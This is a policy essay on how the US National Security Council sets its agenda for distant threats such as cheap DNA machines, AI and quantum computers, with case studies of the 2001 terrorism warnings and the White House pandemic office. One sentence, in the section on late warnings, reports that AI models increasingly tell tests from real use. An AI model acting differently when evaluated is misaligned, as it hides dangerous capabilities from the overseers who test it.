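"Presidents get the national security process they deserve," Stephen Hadley said in an interview for *Process Makes Perfect*, which presents the remark as its most important conclusion. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, prepared the study with the conservative Hoover Institution for the incoming Trump administration in 2016, after interviewing senior officials from both parties. Madeleine Albright, Bill Clinton's second secretary of state, agreed that the process has to suit the president, because presidents make decisions in different ways. When formal procedures go against a president's habits, he works around them until he finds others he likes. The study adds that if a president can't keep out of tactical decisions, there is little point in holding NSC strategy meetings for him.

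In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Former National Security Advisors* in 2025, Hadley said that Congress leaves the structure of the NSC staff open so that each president can tailor it, and that major initiatives often come from the president, the administration's "chief strategist". Tom Donilon, one of Obama's national security advisers, added that directorates will and should reflect the priorities of the country and the president, though he thought several technological subjects needed White House attention. If they are right, a technology directorate is mostly a sign that the president already cares about technology, and it would do little to interest a president who doesn't.

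Staff can create some of the demand themselves. Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser under Obama, told Center for American Progress interviewers that staff sometimes spotted an opportunity for the president and then built a process around it. An official worried about DNA machines might therefore get further by offering the president an initiative, such as an international agreement to screen orders, than by sending another warning.

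Snyder's meeting records give this view some support. He found that the council took up about 0.4 more crisis items per meeting when the president's party controlled both houses of Congress, so even emergencies seem to reach the agenda more easily when the politics are favourable. He found no such link for noncrisis items and concluded that politics plays no part in when presidents address them. That conclusion is too strong, because the margin of error is about 0.44 items either way, so he could have missed a link about as large as the one for crisis items.

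His model also gives each president a separate baseline, so it can't show how much a president's own preferences matter. The raw averages suggest they matter a good deal. Eisenhower's meetings covered 2.4 more items on average than Nixon's, four times the estimated effect of taking up a crisis, although Nixon settled much of his business outside those meetings.

Hadley's maxim is hard to disprove because it fits both a White House that holds its long-range meetings and one that cancels them. In a longer version of the remark, he said that presidents can pick the system they want, or ignore it and get a dysfunctional one. This makes the president responsible for neglect, but it doesn't show that he wanted the result. An empty agenda is also poor evidence of what a president values. Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under Obama, recalled that officials met about China only when a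 summit or another major meeting with the Chinese was coming up, yet few people would conclude that Obama thought China unimportant.

Relying on the president's interests can also create blind spots. Susan Rice told the Council on Foreign Relations that a top-down process makes them more likely, because officials may never raise the alternatives. She was criticising the second Trump administration from outside, and acknowledged that she couldn't be certain how it worked. But the problem would arise under any president, because a president can't ask for a paper on DNA machines until someone explains that they matter.

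### Why waiting can be sensible

Many predicted threats never arrive. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government decided to vaccinate the whole country. Its advisers had considered storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared, but doubted there would be time to distribute it. When vaccinations began months later, no related case had appeared anywhere else, and the pandemic never came. The decision may still have been right, since even a small chance of another 1918 might have justified the expense. But no government could respond on that scale to every such warning.

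Officials who act early on a new technology may also target the wrong version of it. They might write safety rules for today's DNA machines just before manufacturers switch to a different design. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Early action on AI can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

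Waiting has its own drawback, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains through a dilemma associated with the scholar David Collingridge. At first, nobody knows enough about a technology to control it well. By the time its risks are clear, companies and users have adapted to it and will resist changes.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, worked out how such considerations combine in the case of pollution. A government usually can't recover what it spends on a policy, which favours waiting for better information. But the damage may be permanent too, which favours acting early. In one version of the model, the harm from each unit of pollution drifts unpredictably over time, and the government should act once:

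harm = γ/(γ − 1) × break-even harm

The break-even harm is the level at which the benefits of acting just cover the costs. The government should wait until the harm reaches γ times that level. If the harm has no trend, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm varies from year to year. With r at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, γ is 2, so the threshold for acting is twice the break-even level. More uncertainty raises that threshold, while longer-lasting pollution lowers it by reducing the break-even level.

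This model suits a harm that changes gradually and visibly, but is less suited to a virus that might give no clear sign until someone releases it.

### Acting now or after a warning

The timing of the warning matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will use a DNA machine within ten years to cause an epidemic that does $100 billion in damage. The government can spend $8 billion now on safeguards for the machines, but there is a one-in-four chance that the technology will change and make the safeguards useless.

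Alternatively, the government can wait for a warning sign, such as a failed attempt, which appears only if the threat is real. It then spends $10 billion on a rushed programme that always works if the sign comes in time. If the sign comes too late, the government spends nothing and suffers the full damage. Let L be the chance that a real threat gives its warning too late. The average costs, in billions of dollars, are:

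act now = 8 + 0.20 × 0.25 × 100 = 13

wait = 0.20 × [(1 − L) × 10 + L × 100] = 2 + 18L

| Chance that the warning comes too late | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 billion | $13 billion | Wait |
| 25% | $6.5 billion | $13 billion | Wait |
| 50% | $11 billion | $13 billion | Wait |
| 61% | $13 billion | $13 billion | About equal |
| 75% | $15.5 billion | $13 billion | Act now |
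| 100% | $20 billion | $13 billion | Act now |

Doing nothing would cost $20 billion on average, so the early safeguards would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But waiting for a warning before acting would cost even less than the early safeguards, unless the chance that the warning comes late exceeds about 61 per cent.

The answer depends on how damaging and how likely an epidemic is. If the damage were $1 trillion, acting now would be cheaper once the chance of a late warning passed 28 per cent. As the damage grows further, this threshold approaches 25 per cent, the chance that the early safeguards fail. The cost of the programmes then hardly matters, and the government has to judge whether a late warning is more likely than a failed safeguard. But if the damage stays at $100 billion and the chance of an epidemic is only 5 per cent, waiting is cheaper even if the warning is certain to come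 too late.

A government can also pay for a better warning, and Pindyck notes that it can often begin with limited policies. Suppose that spending $1 billion now on monitoring and preparation would halve the chance of a late warning. If that chance started at 50 per cent, the average cost would fall to $7.5 billion, well below the cost of passive waiting or full action. With these figures, monitoring costs less on average than passive waiting whenever the initial chance of a late warning is above 11 per cent, and it always costs less than full action. A threat can therefore deserve low priority for expensive action but high priority for monitoring.

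The chance of a late warning is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss a dangerous capability before they release a model. With quantum computers, part of the harm may come before any warning, because attackers can copy encrypted files before they have a machine that can decrypt them. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for both technologies than a count of past false alarms would suggest.

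### A list that seldom shrinks

Letting some threats wait requires deciding which ones, and Drezner (2024) argues in *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything* that Washington rarely does this. He sees a "ratchet effect", in which the foreign policy establishment adds new subjects to national security without removing old ones. As a result, he writes, "if everything is defined as national security, nothing is a national security priority".

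Drezner, a political scientist, made the full argument in Foreign Affairs (2024). Much of his evidence comes from the National Security Strategy, a threat report that presidents are supposed to send Congress every year. Since 1990 the reports have added subjects such as drug trafficking, pandemics and food supplies, and new presidents have mostly kept their predecessors' concerns. Russia, unusually, dropped out after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it later returned.

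He blames this partly on politics. Voters seldom mind when an administration exaggerates a threat, but they remember when it plays down one that becomes a crisis. Agencies also want to protect their funding, and specialists don't want their training to lose value. These incentives encourage officials to keep a threat on the list even if they do nothing about it, which may help explain why a threat can appear in strategy after strategy without reaching the deputies.

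However, Drezner's evidence mostly concerns documents and speeches, and a longer list of threats doesn't necessarily take up more of officials' time. The evidence shows that calling something a priority conveys little, but it doesn't explain why a particular threat failed to get a meeting. He proposes sorting threats by when they are likely to do harm, with AI among the medium-term ones, and publishing an annual scorecard that ranks them. Officials could then give a threat less weight without dismissing it.

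### When security drives out other purposes

People also seek the security label because it brings money. Around 2000, officials began describing HIV/AIDS as a security threat that could topple African governments. Drezner thinks they may have exaggerated, but the argument helped raise funds for an American programme credited with saving millions of lives. Think Global Health links his essay to a longer debate about whether to present health problems as security threats.

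The security label can also narrow a subject. Modern Diplomacy's *The Securitization of Everything* (2026) says that trade, industry and infrastructure once had their own bureaucracies, laws and political supporters, and complains that "a semiconductor is now a weapon". It concedes that some of the threats are real. McCord and Weinberg also worried about "over-securitizing" and made avoiding it one of their criteria for reform.

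Laboratories might use the DNA machines to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests. If the White House considers the machines only as a possible weapon, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies will probably dominate the discussion, and the researchers burdened by new restrictions may have nobody to speak for them. A low place on the NSC's agenda could then be better, provided that the health department or the White House science office takes up the subject. If neither does, keeping it away from the NSC only leaves no office responsible for it.

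A focus on grave dangers can displace other concerns even outside government. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They announced the change and explained that other assessments, including one by a UN panel, would consider the broader issues. Readers can therefore judge whether the omissions were justified.

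### Drift or decision

The arguments for waiting are strongest when someone has weighed the threat and decided to wait. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, described a less deliberate process in his interview for the Center for American Progress study. He said officials sometimes spent a lot of time on issues in which the United States had little at stake, and not nearly enough on those that mattered more.

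The study found that many crucial choices about how presidents organised their policymaking resulted from "drift rather than deliberate decision". That finding doesn't cover which threats they postponed, but a process that nobody chose is likely to produce some unintended delays. Flournoy described a simple check. She and three colleagues from the State Department, the NSC and the military had lunch every week and asked, among other things, what the deputies should be discussing but weren't.

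When the deputies decide to wait, they could record the decision on a single page. For the DNA machines, the page would give their reasons and their estimate of the chance that a warning will come too late. As in Fuerth's plan, it would also name an owner, a review date and the sign that would reopen the question. At a March 1976 meeting, the vaccine adviser Russell Alexander asked what information might change the plan for swine flu, but the group didn't pursue his question. The question would have been just as useful if the plan had been to do nothing.

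Officials have reasons to avoid writing such a page. James Steinberg, a deputy secretary of state under Obama, said that departments carry out a decision more thoughtfully when the record explains the reasoning. But officials resist recording their reasoning because confidentiality is hard to maintain and people sometimes agree on an action for different reasons. They may also fear blame if the threat becomes real. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, publicly described an American defence perimeter that did not include Korea, and North Korea invaded the South less than six months later.

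Drezner's public scorecard would expose officials to the same risk. A classified record would expose them less, and the next administration could still learn from it whether its predecessors had decided to wait or had lost track of the subject.

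## Two tests: the terrorism warnings of 2001 and the pandemic office

Both sides of this debate argue mostly from how the White House ought to work. Two episodes help test whether senior attention or a dedicated office changes what the government does. Cabinet members met constantly about terrorism in December 1999, but in 2001 they held no meeting on al-Qaeda until September, even though the same official still ran the counterterrorism staff. Presidents have opened and closed White House offices for disease outbreaks several times, most controversially in 2018, less than two years before COVID-19 appeared. Although neither case concerns technology policy as such, officials in both knew about a grave danger but not when it would arrive.

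### An office with a way to the top

By 1999, terrorism had much of what McCord and Weinberg later wanted for technology. Richard Clarke, the NSC's counterterrorism coordinator, had a specialist staff and had chaired the Counterterrorism Security Group since 1992. This working-level committee brought together the senior counterterrorism officials from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and other agencies.

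Clarke also had unusual access to cabinet members. Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, let the group bypass the deputies and report directly to the cabinet members, and Clarke sat with them almost as an equal. *From Threat to Threat*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes this arrangement. The bipartisan commission investigated al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

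The cabinet members concerned met without aides as the "Small Group". The 9/11 Commission's *staff statement 8* lists Leon Fuerth, who later wrote the plan for White House foresight, among its usual participants. Berger kept the group small to protect secrets, but the secrecy also kept information from many generals and admirals. They never had the clearance to see the papers on al-Qaeda that reached the military's Joint Staff in a red package, as the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* recounts.

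### The meetings of December 1999

On 30 November 1999 Jordanian intelligence intercepted a telephone call that sounded like an order to attack. Police arrested 16 people who had been planning to bomb a hotel, border crossings and Christian holy sites. The CIA warned that the plot was probably one of several timed for the new year. On 8 December the Principals Committee met and told Clarke's group to plan how to disrupt the other attacks. Six days later an Algerian named Ahmed Ressam drove off a ferry in Washington state with explosives in his car, and customs officers arrested him.

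For the rest of the month Clarke's group met daily and, by Berger's account, the principals met "constantly". Clarke argued on ABC News in April 2004 that these meetings had stopped the attacks. He said cabinet members came to the White House every day, then went back and looked for "anything that is anywhere in the departments" (The Washington Times, 2004). Salon's *Shaking the trees* (2004) called this flushing out information from within the government.

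The meetings led the FBI to share more. It normally shared almost nothing about its investigations, partly because it feared disclosing evidence that might go to a grand jury. During the alert its officials briefed in person, and Berger told the 9/11 Commission that they found it hard to hold back in front of a cabinet-rank group. On 22 December the FBI director described wiretaps, searches in Montreal and a suspicious organisation in Brooklyn. Once the alert ended and senior officials stopped watching, the FBI went back to saying little, which is about as clear a sign of their influence as such records can provide.

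It is much less clear that the meetings stopped an attack. Jordan made its arrests before the principals had met. Diana Dean, the customs inspector who sent Ressam for a second check, credited her "training and experience", and the commission concluded that the national alert apparently played no part. Investigators first guessed that his target was in Seattle, and learned that it was Los Angeles airport only when they re-examined evidence in 2000. Al-Qaeda also tried to bomb an American warship in Yemen on 3 January 2000, but the attackers' overloaded boat sank, and Washington did not learn of the attempt at the time.

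The alert may have contributed to a later failure. In early January the CIA followed several suspects to a meeting in Malaysia, then lost them in Bangkok. Berger and the FBI director knew about the meeting. Two of the men, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, flew to Los Angeles on 15 January and later took part in the 11 September attacks. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told the commission that his overworked staff had perhaps suffered a letdown after the long hours of the alert.

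### Seven months to a meeting

Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's first national security adviser, kept Clarke and his whole staff when she arrived in January 2001. She called this a rare step for a new administration. But she no longer let him report directly to the cabinet, because she thought his committee, like all the others, should report through the deputies.

On 25 January Clarke sent Rice a memorandum asking "urgently" for a principals' review of al-Qaeda. He wanted the cabinet to decide whether the group was "a first order threat" or a smaller worry that alarmists had exaggerated. The dates in the commission's account show what happened to the request:

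| Date in 2001 | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Clarke asks for a principals' meeting |
| 7 March | Some deputies discuss his proposals informally and decide nothing on them |
| 30 April | The full Deputies Committee discusses al-Qaeda and orders wider reviews of policy on Pakistan and Afghanistan |
| 7 June | The White House circulates a draft presidential directive |
| July | The deputies move towards agreement on a last approach to the Taliban, followed by a larger covert programme |
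| 4 September | The principals meet and approve the directive |
| 10 September | The deputies agree on a three-phase strategy against the Taliban |

The meeting took place 222 days after Clarke's request. In *Testimony Before the 9/11 Commission*, Clarke (2004) said that going through the deputies had slowed the work "enormously, by months". He thought the principals could have met in July, but their calendar was full, and many were on holiday in August.

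Rice took longer because Pakistan supported the Taliban, who sheltered al-Qaeda, and she thought a strategy against the terrorists would fail without new policies toward both Pakistan and Afghanistan. Clarke answered that the principals had discussed Iraq and Sudan without waiting for a similar policy review. He also wanted to settle smaller decisions separately and at once, such as whether to arm the Predator drone. Both positions are reasonable, and officials would face the same choice with a technology threat. If the deputies insisted on a complete biotechnology policy before they discussed DNA machines, the machines might spread while officials worked on the policy.

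As with Berlin in the spring of 1948, officials met often enough to have taken up terrorism sooner. Lee Hamilton, vice chair of the 9/11 Commission, told Rice that the principals had met about 100 times before they discussed it. Rice replied in the commission's *Ninth Public Hearing* (2004) that her files showed 33 meetings, three of them partly about terrorism unrelated to al-Qaeda. Even her lower figure is about one meeting a week. Clarke said afterwards that he and Rice were looking at the same facts differently, according to The Badger Herald's *Rice testifies in 9/11 investigations*.

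When the meeting finally took place, it settled less than Clarke had hoped. The principals approved the directive with little discussion. They agreed that the government needed an armed Predator but left open whether the CIA or the Pentagon would fire its missiles. Nobody had found the money for the covert programme. An earlier meeting might have ended the same way, and it probably would not have produced the armed drone sooner, because engineers were still fixing technical problems with its missiles.

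### The summer of 2001

Rice also denied that the absence of a principals' meeting amounted to a lack of attention. The president saw the CIA director, George Tenet, almost every morning and received more than 40 intelligence items about Bin Ladin between January and September. When warnings surged in June and July, Clarke's group met often, sometimes daily, and Rice spoke to the secretaries of state and defense by telephone each day. She argued that bringing cabinet members to the White House daily would have pulled their counterterrorism experts away from disrupting plots.

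The government's record abroad supports her. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes operations against al-Qaeda cells involving 20 countries, up from eight in December 1999. The United States also closed its embassy in Yemen and moved warships out of port in Bahrain. Agencies did this without a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda.

The warnings led to very little action at home. On 5 July Clarke met officials from the FBI, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the immigration service and other domestic agencies. Several attendees recalled being told not to pass on the threat information, though an NSC official remembered telling them to do what they could with it. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to send to her field offices but never received one. The FAA gave airlines general warnings but ordered no new security measures at checkpoints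 or on aircraft.

Roger Cressey, Clarke's deputy, told the commission that the two responses differed because agencies working overseas had faced such threats before and had a "playbook", so they needed no direction. Domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to write one. Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, did not think it was their job to coordinate those agencies, and they relied on Clarke's group to connect foreign and domestic threats. Senior attention therefore seems to have mattered most where agencies had no established routine. They usually have none for a new technology; no department, for example, has handled a virus made on a cheap machine.

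Jamie Gorelick, a commission member who had been deputy attorney general under Clinton, pressed Rice on this point. She said the secretary of transportation and the head of the FAA had no idea of the threat, even though their agencies had sent people to Clarke's meetings. She did not believe that specialists several levels down could achieve what cabinet members could. Rice answered that Clarke had never asked her to convene or telephone the domestic agencies.

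### Would daily meetings have exposed the plot?

The best evidence for Clarke's view comes from the last weeks of August. The FBI had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. CIA officials briefed Tenet on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the acting head of the FBI did not hear about it until 11 September. Around the same time, FBI analysts discovered that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July, but the request to find him went to New York marked "Routine", which allowed 30 days.

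If Tenet and the FBI director had met every day, Tenet might well have mentioned the flight student, and the director might then have asked his agents what else they knew. Clarke testified that he would like to think he would have put the two hijackers' names and photographs on every front page, but that he could not be sure.

The meetings would also have had to continue until Moussaoui's arrest. By 27 July the surge in warnings had stopped. Clarke urged everyone to stay ready, but in January 2000 the government had relaxed soon after the expected date of the attacks passed, so a repeat of the 1999 effort, starting in late June 2001, might have ended too soon. On 6 August the president received a report headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", and neither Clarke's group nor any other NSC body met to discuss it.

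The two periods differed in too many other ways to serve as a clean comparison:

| | December 1999 | Summer 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date | Around New Year | July at first, then unknown |
| Evidence of a plot in the United States | A man arrested with explosives | Nothing specific; most reports pointed abroad |
| Cabinet-level meetings on al-Qaeda | Frequent | None until 4 September |
| News coverage | Front pages and evening news | Very little |
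| Other worries | Computer failures at the millennium (Y2K) | None that put the public on alert |

The commission called the 1999 effort "the millennium exception" and attributed it largely to the factors in the last two rows. Everyone was already on edge about Y2K computer problems, and the arrests were all over the news. Local police and airport managers received information they had never seen before. The commission considered this open sharing at least as important a cause as Y2K, and did not single out the daily meetings.

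The main witnesses were also defending their own records. Clarke had just published a book criticizing the Bush administration. In a 2002 press briefing, he had stressed the positive side of the same events, which he said the White House had asked him to do. Rice was still in office, and the commission's executive director, Philip Zelikow, had advised her during the transition. But the commission had the memoranda and the meeting dates, so the delay itself is not in doubt.

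Clarke and Rice agreed that adopting Clarke's January proposals at once would not have prevented the attacks. His plan aimed to weaken al-Qaeda in Afghanistan over three to five years, and two of the future hijackers had first entered the United States a year before he proposed it. Bob Kerrey, another member of the commission, thought that following Clarke's 1998 advice would have substantially reduced the risk. The 222-day delay is good evidence that losing direct access slowed a decision, though it does little to show that a faster decision would have saved lives.

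### Making imagination routine

The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Its best-known recommendation for addressing the failure of imagination was to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

Some officials had considered before the September 11 attacks that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He said his concern about such an attack came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence reports. In 1999 FAA analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among several possibilities, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the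 idea as unrealistic.

None of these ideas led to lasting defences. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks, which the 9/11 Commission reduced to four steps:

- **Imagine the attack.** Analysts work out how an enemy might carry it out. Studying a suicide hijacking would soon have shown that al-Qaeda lacked people who could fly large jets.
- **Choose telltale signs.** One would have been suspected terrorists taking flying lessons.
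- **Look for those signs.** Agencies would have asked the FBI for such reports. An agent in Arizona wrote one in July 2001, and Moussaoui's arrest followed in August.
- **Prepare defences.** These might have included stronger cockpit doors and different training for aircrews.

The commission concluded that nobody had really tried the method on this kind of attack, so it had not failed. The commission's example is persuasive but benefits from hindsight, as the commission warned. Clarke pointed out that agencies had received tens of thousands of threat reports, probably more, over five or six years. Analysts who applied the four steps to every kind of attack might have produced a list of warning signs too long for anyone to track.

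The steps closely resemble Fuerth's later scheme, in which named indicators trigger a review, and they also need staff. In 2000 Tenet recognised that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center did too little long-range analysis. The decision to add about ten analysts counted as a major bureaucratic victory, but the centre struggled to find them, and the new branch's chief did not start work until 10 September 2001.

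A senior official's concern about a threat can also fail to reach the agencies below. In a December 1998 memorandum, Tenet wrote "We are at war" and demanded that the intelligence agencies spare no resources against al-Qaeda. Only a handful of people received it. The head of the National Security Agency thought it applied to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

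### Pandemic offices before and after Ebola

The incoming Bush administration kept the White House's counterterrorism office but dropped its health security post, which Bill Clinton had created on the NSC staff in 1998 for Kenneth Bernard, a public health doctor. After the anthrax letters to politicians and journalists in autumn 2001, Bush's White House set up a biodefence office and brought Bernard back. Barack Obama's administration merged the homeland security staff into the NSC in 2009 and divided the biodefence work among other directorates. Reports that earlier offices had opened and closed are therefore broadly right, although the offices differed in size and duties.

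In 2014 Ebola spread through West Africa, and Obama had to appoint a temporary coordinator, Ron Klain, to manage the American response. The NSC then created a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense, led by Beth Cameron, a biologist. Her staff drew on the Ebola experience to write a playbook of questions and decisions for the early days of an outbreak.

The first Trump administration kept the directorate for more than a year, under Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer. In May 2018 John Bolton, the new national security adviser, merged it with the directorates for arms control and for terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction. Ziemer left the week Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak.

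### Cameron against Morrison

The merger attracted little public attention until COVID-19 arrived. In *The Washington Post* in March 2020, Cameron wrote that the White House had dissolved her old office and that this had contributed to a slow response. She argued that a working directorate would have pressed agencies early about testing, protective equipment and hospital staff, and would have had a senior leader who could take problems straight to the national security adviser.

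Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper three days later that the administration had not dissolved the pandemic office. He said it had combined three overlapping teams to shrink a bloated NSC staff, and that the biodefence experts had stayed. He argued that the combined team was stronger, and credited it with a national biodefence strategy, an order on modernising flu vaccines, and the coordination of American help against Ebola in Congo.

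Cameron and Morrison disagreed less about the facts than the headlines suggested. Cameron accepted that biological experts remained in the White House, and Morrison accepted that the separate directorate no longer existed. The main loss was a senior director who worked only on disease. Morrison's successor also had to cover nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons, so a crisis over Iran or North Korea could take time away from work on pandemics. Morrison's list shows that the team kept producing policy, but not whether it would have produced more as a separate office.

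Both were defending offices they had led. Cameron conceded that nobody could measure the full effect of the 2018 decision, and the evidence from early 2020 is mixed. In April 2020, *The New York Times* reported that the merged directorate had received intelligence in early January predicting that the virus would reach the United States. Within weeks, its staff raised the possibility of keeping people home from work. On 28 January Robert O'Brien, by then the national security adviser, told Trump that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. The White House restricted travel from China three days later but did not recommend broad social distancing until mid-March.

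The remaining staff noticed the danger and warned the president, as supporters of a separate office would have wanted. A more senior health official might have pushed harder, or might have met the same resistance. The case for a separate office is stronger on testing. The first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and laboratories lost weeks. A White House office could not have prevented the fault, but one that worked only on pandemics might have noticed the delay sooner and pressed for alternatives.

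Death tolls can't settle the dispute either. President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 and put Cameron back in charge, but more Americans died of COVID-19 that year than in 2020. New variants spread, many people refused vaccines, and a separate White House team managed most of the response. Blaming the directorate for those deaths would be absurd, and for similar reasons nobody can attribute a particular share of the 2020 deaths to its absence.

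### An office that Congress created

Congress tried to end the cycle of opening and closing White House pandemic offices. A law that Biden signed in December 2022 created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. Its director advises the president, coordinates the departments' preparations and has a seat on the NSC. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired air force general, and took over the work of the White House's COVID-19 team. The NSC kept its own health security directorate.

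In 2025 the second Trump administration chose Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and former health official, to lead biosecurity and pandemic work at the White House. He left in July. Press reports that year described the office Congress had created as having little or no staff. The NSC has gone through another shake-up since, so the staffing may have changed.

The office still existed by law, but it had no staff to write a playbook or warn anyone. In 2001, by contrast, Clarke had a full staff and detailed proposals but had lost direct access to the people who could approve them.

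## What lasts when the president changes

The pandemic office at least still exists in law, so a later president could staff it again without new legislation. Most of the NSC's other arrangements lack that protection. The 1947 act specifies very little about how the council should work, as Adams-Smith explains, and each president decides the rest, usually in one of the administration's first directives. Eisenhower's boards, Hadley's planning committee and Obama's foresight meetings all depended on such decisions. Grenoble admits in his Belfer Center paper that the committees he proposes would have the same weakness, because a later president could erase them "with the stroke of a pen".

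Some arrangements have lasted for decades without a law requiring them. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, NSC staff secretly helped sell arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The Tower Commission, which investigated the affair, recommended in 1987 that the national security adviser act as an honest broker and that the staff stay out of operations. It advised against putting these rules into law because it trusted later advisers to follow them. President Reagan accepted its reforms in full, and Scowcroft built the four levels of committees two years later. Presidents of both parties kept the committees, probably because a new president needs a way to settle disputes between departments from the first week. Planning for a threat ten years away offers a new president much less, since most of the benefit will go to a successor.

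### The dismissals of 2025

Curlee thinks 2025 proved that the Tower Commission's trust was misplaced. She was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programmes when the dismissals began, and she describes three waves. On 22 January, the third day of the new administration, the White House told 160 detailees on a staff call to clear their desks. On 2 April, just after an outside activist gave the president a list of supposed enemies in his administration, it dismissed Curlee and several senior directors whom Trump's own team had appointed, including the one for technology. On 1 May it removed the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and his deputy, along with dozens of career staff who had joined since the inauguration.

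Earlier handovers were less abrupt. Trump kept about 50 of Obama's officials in 2017, and most of Trump's career staff stayed for weeks or months under Biden in 2021.

Curlee counts 186 NSC policy staff when Biden left office and fewer than 50 by June 2025. Other counts differ because administrations include different people, and some count the Situation Room and clerical staff. Adams-Smith puts Obama's staff at about 300, which reflects Obama's merger of the homeland security staff into the NSC.

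The cuts were uneven. The Middle East directorate went from ten officers to five, while the counterterrorism directorate and the homeland security adviser's office grew. This fits the sceptics' view that the staff follows the president's priorities, regardless of its formal structure.

Nobody arranged for the departing officials to brief their successors. For days, and sometimes weeks, new appointees could not see certain intelligence because the officers who could have arranged their access had left. The White House could fix that fairly quickly, but replacing an official who had followed the price of DNA machines for two years would be harder, because a newcomer might not know to look into the subject.

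### Why the White House cut the staff

Marco Rubio told Axios in May 2025 that a smaller staff matched the council's original purpose and would work better with the departments. Adams-Smith says senior officials have dismissed concerns by suggesting cabinet members who "get along" and share the president's aims need little coordination. O'Brien and Gray made a similar case from outside the administration.

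Curlee emphasises a different motive. Some detailees became whistleblowers in the affair that led to Trump's first impeachment, and she believes this convinced him and his aides that career staff were potential adversaries. She is a critic describing other people's motives, but the list of supposed enemies suggests that the staff's loyalty mattered as well as its size.

Two cabinet secretaries who trust each other may need only a phone call to settle a dispute they already know about, when a committee would take a month. But their trust does little to draw attention to a subject neither has raised, and it disappears when one of them leaves.

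Curlee promised a second article with detailed proposals, including possible changes to the law. In her first, she calls for protecting officials who dissent and predicts that the hardest part of rebuilding will be persuading career officers to serve at the White House again. The cyber experts the White House added in November 2026 may strengthen the staff, but the next president could dismiss them just as easily.

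### What Congress can fix in place

Congress has tried harder to restrain the NSC staff than to preserve it. In December 2016 a senior military fellow wrote for CNAS (2016) that many former cabinet-level leaders wanted the incoming president to shrink the staff. A cap of 200 became law that month. The cap could not prevent the cuts of 2025, because Congress had not planned for a president who wanted too few staff.

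Congress could add a minimum staffing requirement. But a president who resented it might fill the posts with people who had no access and nothing to do, or leave them empty, as seems to have happened at the pandemic office.

A law worked better for cyber security than for pandemics. In May 2018, the month he merged the pandemic directorate, John Bolton also abolished the post of White House cyber coordinator, which he could do because it rested only on a presidential decision. In January 2021 Congress created the post of National Cyber Director, with Senate confirmation and a separate office. The second Trump administration has kept the post and in June 2026 gave its holder a leading role in replacing the government's encryption. A law can keep an office available, but it can't make a president want to use it. The pandemic office also had a law behind it, so the difference probably lies in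 what the president wanted.

Congress can also demand documents from presidents, as it has with the National Security Strategy since 1986. The law specifies what the strategy should address and calls for one every year, but leaves the process to the White House. Grenoble says the task naturally fell to the NSC, where advisers and senior staff had to set aside people and time for it. Since 2001, however, presidents have published only about one per term.

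Grenoble suggests more reports of this kind: a 50-year outlook on national power, a 20-year forecast of defence and intelligence spending, and a small set of contingency plans covering several departments. He doubts that the NSC would spare the staff for this work unless Congress required it. He does not propose direct congressional oversight of the NSC, and he concedes that former NSC officials rarely want Congress more involved.

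Required reports can turn into paperwork. An outlook for the next 50 years would probably be vague enough for every department to approve, and nobody who wrote it would still be in office when events proved it wrong. By Drezner's account, the National Security Strategy has already listed threats without obliging anyone to act. Contingency plans look more useful because they have to state which department will do what. Requirements are also less likely to turn into paperwork when the law tells a named official to complete, by a certain date, a task that outsiders can check. The government has managed one technology threat in roughly this way since 2022.

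### Deadlines for a machine that does not exist

A quantum computer that can break today's public-key encryption may be ten years away or much further, so on most days nobody has to think about it. In May 2022 President Biden gave officials dates on which they would have to. His memorandum, the White House's *Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022), set the goal of removing as much of the risk "as is feasible by 2035". That wording is loose, but several of the duties beneath it were precise:

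- **By May 2023, and every year afterwards,** each civilian agency had to list the computer systems that a quantum computer could break into.
- **By 18 October 2023, and every year afterwards,** the National Cyber Director had to report to the national security adviser and the budget director on progress, costs and the timetable.
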